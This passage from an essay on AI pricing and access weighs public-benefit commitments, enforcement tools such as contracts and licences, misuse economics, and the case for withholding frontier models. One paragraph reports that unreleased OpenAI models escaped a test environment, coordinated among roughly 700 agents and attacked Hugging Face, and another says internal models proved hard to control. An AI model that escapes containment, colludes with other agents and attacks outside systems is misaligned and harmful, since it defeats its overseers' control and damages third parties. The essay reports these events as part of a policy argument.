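This structure would protect directors who chose to forgo some profit, but it doesn't oblige them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, so a customer priced out of Claude has no claim. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding whether it is benefiting society. Its firmer commitments concern wealth. It has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's legal status could lead some investors to value the shares less, as one would expect if they take its commitment to public benefit seriously.

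### A vaccine sold without profit

AstraZeneca promised, with the University of Oxford, to sell its Covid vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and permanently in low- and middle-income countries. The European Union paid about 1.78 euros a dose, compared with 15.50 euros for Pfizer's vaccine. But South Africa agreed to pay 5.25 dollars a dose for a batch made in India, more than twice the European price.

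The promise to richer countries depended on when the pandemic ended, and AstraZeneca kept some control over deciding when that was. The Financial Times reported in October 2020 that an agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer allowed the company to treat the pandemic as over from July 2021. In November 2021, AstraZeneca announced it would begin earning a modest profit on new orders. The World Health Organization did not declare the global emergency over until May 2023.

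The change probably did little harm. Sales of the vaccine fell from about 4 billion dollars in 2021 to under 2 billion in 2022 and almost nothing in 2023, as demand for Covid vaccines shrank and many governments chose rival products. Customers of a developer far ahead of its rivals would not have such alternatives, and a promise to sell at cost "until the technology matures" would let the developer decide when that had happened. It would be safer for the promise to last until a fixed date, or until an outside body judges that a stated condition has been met.

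### Ways to make a promise hold

**A contract with a government** lets that government sue if the developer breaks its promise. OpenAI has signed one with California that has no end date and can be ended only if both sides consent. A San Francisco court hears disputes. California could insist on these terms because OpenAI wanted the state's approval for its restructuring. Other governments have similar leverage when a developer needs permission to merge, build data centres or sell to public agencies. But a later government may choose not to enforce the terms.

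A term in the company's charter binds future managers. OpenAI's business, for example, already needs the Foundation's consent to change the mission in its charter. A specific rule, such as charging poor countries no more than half the US price, would be easier to enforce than a duty to benefit humanity. But people who control enough votes can usually amend a charter, and a rule written in 2026 might make little sense by 2030.

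If a developer publishes a pricing formula tied to audited cost or to the price of open models, customers can see when the developer breaks its promise. The formula carries no penalty by itself, so it works best in a contract.

A stronger penalty would be a licence that passes to other companies if the developer breaks its promise. The developer could deposit its model with a trustee, who would release it to approved hosts after a breach. Competition among the hosts would then bring the price down without a court having to calculate damages. The trustee would need each new model as it came out, since losing control of an old one would not deter the developer from breaking its promise. The trustee would also have to protect the models from theft.

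Open weights are the most durable commitment to cheap access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't take them back or control what other hosts charge. It can still charge whatever it likes for its next model.

If a model is safe to share with several hosts, the best combination seems to be a price formula in a government contract, backed by a licence that passes to others. The formula keeps the price up to date, and the licence makes breaking the promise expensive. If a model is dangerous, either the licence or open weights could do more harm than a high price would.

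### How cheap access can cause harm

A lower price makes more uses of AI worthwhile, including harmful ones. A criminal who needs 100,000 dollars' worth of AI to steal 50,000 dollars would lose money, but if the price falls by 90 percent, the theft becomes profitable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could be even worse.

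Raising the price for everyone is a poor defence against harmful users, and checking who the users are would do more good. Suppose one user in a million would cause 10 million dollars of damage to other people, an average of 10 dollars per user. Adding that average to the best single price in the one-market example would raise it from 20 dollars to 30. The increase would turn away ten harmless buyers but hardly deter a determined attacker.

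If the damage were 100 million dollars, it would average 100 dollars per user, more than anyone in the example would pay for the service. Selling it to everyone would do more harm than good at any price. If screening stopped 95 percent of attackers, the average would fall to 5 dollars and the service would be worth selling again. The case for withholding a model therefore depends on how much damage a single user could do and how well the developer can screen users.

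Low prices can calm a race between developers or make it worse. Wide access lets rivals train their own models on answers from a leader's model, which shrinks the lead. In Bova and colleagues' model, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers safety from 0.4 to 0.2. But a leader that expects to charge close to cost also has less to gain from winning. A binding price limit on every developer could therefore calm a race, while a price war that one of them expects to win could make it worse.

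Schnidman and Korinek find that competitive markets would provide too little safety. Suppose safeguards cost 5 dollars a unit and prevent 15 dollars of harm to people other than the buyer. If several developers sell at their cost of 20 dollars a unit, one that adds the safeguards has to charge 25 and loses its customers. A monopolist that added them would see its profit fall from 1,600 dollars to about 1,406. It could survive the loss but has no financial reason to accept it. A rule requiring safeguards from everyone would let developers charge 25 dollars without being undercut.

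Real developers face the same pressure. The political scientist Sarah Kreps asked in ABC News whether American companies would loosen their safeguards as they compete with open Chinese models that answer more freely. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow development of stronger models unless the rest of the industry does.

### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI has a committee that can delay or stop a release. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes conditions that require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the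 testimony, found this encouraging but saw no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own.

In August, OpenAI preliminarily judged that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. It paused some of the training and testing and promised new safeguards. From October, however, American public employees could get GPT-6 Astra through their agencies, so the restriction only delayed access.

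Refusing to sell a model does not protect the public if the developer can't contain it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it had not released escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

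*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in internal tests.

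OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The account relies on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to influence the debate, but the July attack makes their worry credible.

### Who gains from a model that stays inside

People who favour withholding dangerous models can point out that a developer can release a model later but can't undo an attack made with it. A poor person also gains little from cheap AI if attackers use it to shut down the local hospital. If the danger is large enough, developers should withhold the model, whatever the effect on equality.

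However, a developer can still make money from a model it withholds. In the translation example, the only agency with AI kept the whole saving. A developer would be in the same position if it used its best model to run its own translation business, design drugs or write software. Customers would gain nothing until a rival caught up, and the developer could meanwhile use the model to build a better one. Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, as Nolan reports.

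Outsiders can sometimes benefit from a model they cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can now build on the proof. But Anthropic chose where to use the model, and cancer researchers with an urgent problem of their own could not buy time on it.

How a developer uses a model it withholds from sale helps show whether safety is its real motive. It loses revenue if it uses the model only for safety research, but it may earn more than it would have from selling access if it uses the model to enter its customers' industries. A government that accepts the case for withholding could require the developer to report its internal uses of the model and pay the resulting profits into a public fund. The government should also have outsiders check the claimed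 danger because, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has never publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security".

### Weaker models for everyone, stronger ones after checks

A middle course is to sell weaker models widely and stronger ones only to users the developer has vetted. This is consistent with OpenAI's principle, quoted by Gardels, that taking part in the economy should not depend on the most powerful models. Mills describes another version, in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and sell narrower products for science, mathematics and business.

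For many users, the loss would be small. A farmer who wants to identify a crop disease needs only a model good enough for that task, and at the rate Roodman measured, such a model becomes far cheaper within a year. The loss is greater when users compete, as when a small accounting firm's larger rival gets the strongest agents first.

Vetting tends to favour large organisations in rich countries. Suppose a check on identity, security and intended use costs 5,000 dollars. This adds half a percent to the bill of a bank that spends 1 million dollars a year on AI, but a clinic that spends 2,000 dollars a year would pay more for the check than for the AI. A developer may also find it easier to verify a bank in New York than a clinic in rural Kenya, and may refuse the clinic to avoid the trouble.

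Developers or governments could pay for the checks, and universities or health ministries could vouch for small users in their own countries. The same approach could give priority to the research that Schnidman and Korinek want to favour. A developer that knows who its users are and what they do can also offer poorer users a lower price with less fear that they will resell their access.

Narrow products are easier to make safe, since a tool that only reads medical scans is of little use to a hacker. They also let a developer set a different price for each industry. It could sell the medical tool cheaply to poor hospitals, or charge hospitals everywhere close to the most they would pay. Customers of a general model can find uses the developer never thought of and keep much of the gain from them, but they lose that chance when the developer sells only narrow products and decides which uses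 to offer. If safety requires narrow products, a price formula for essential ones, such as medical tools, becomes more important.
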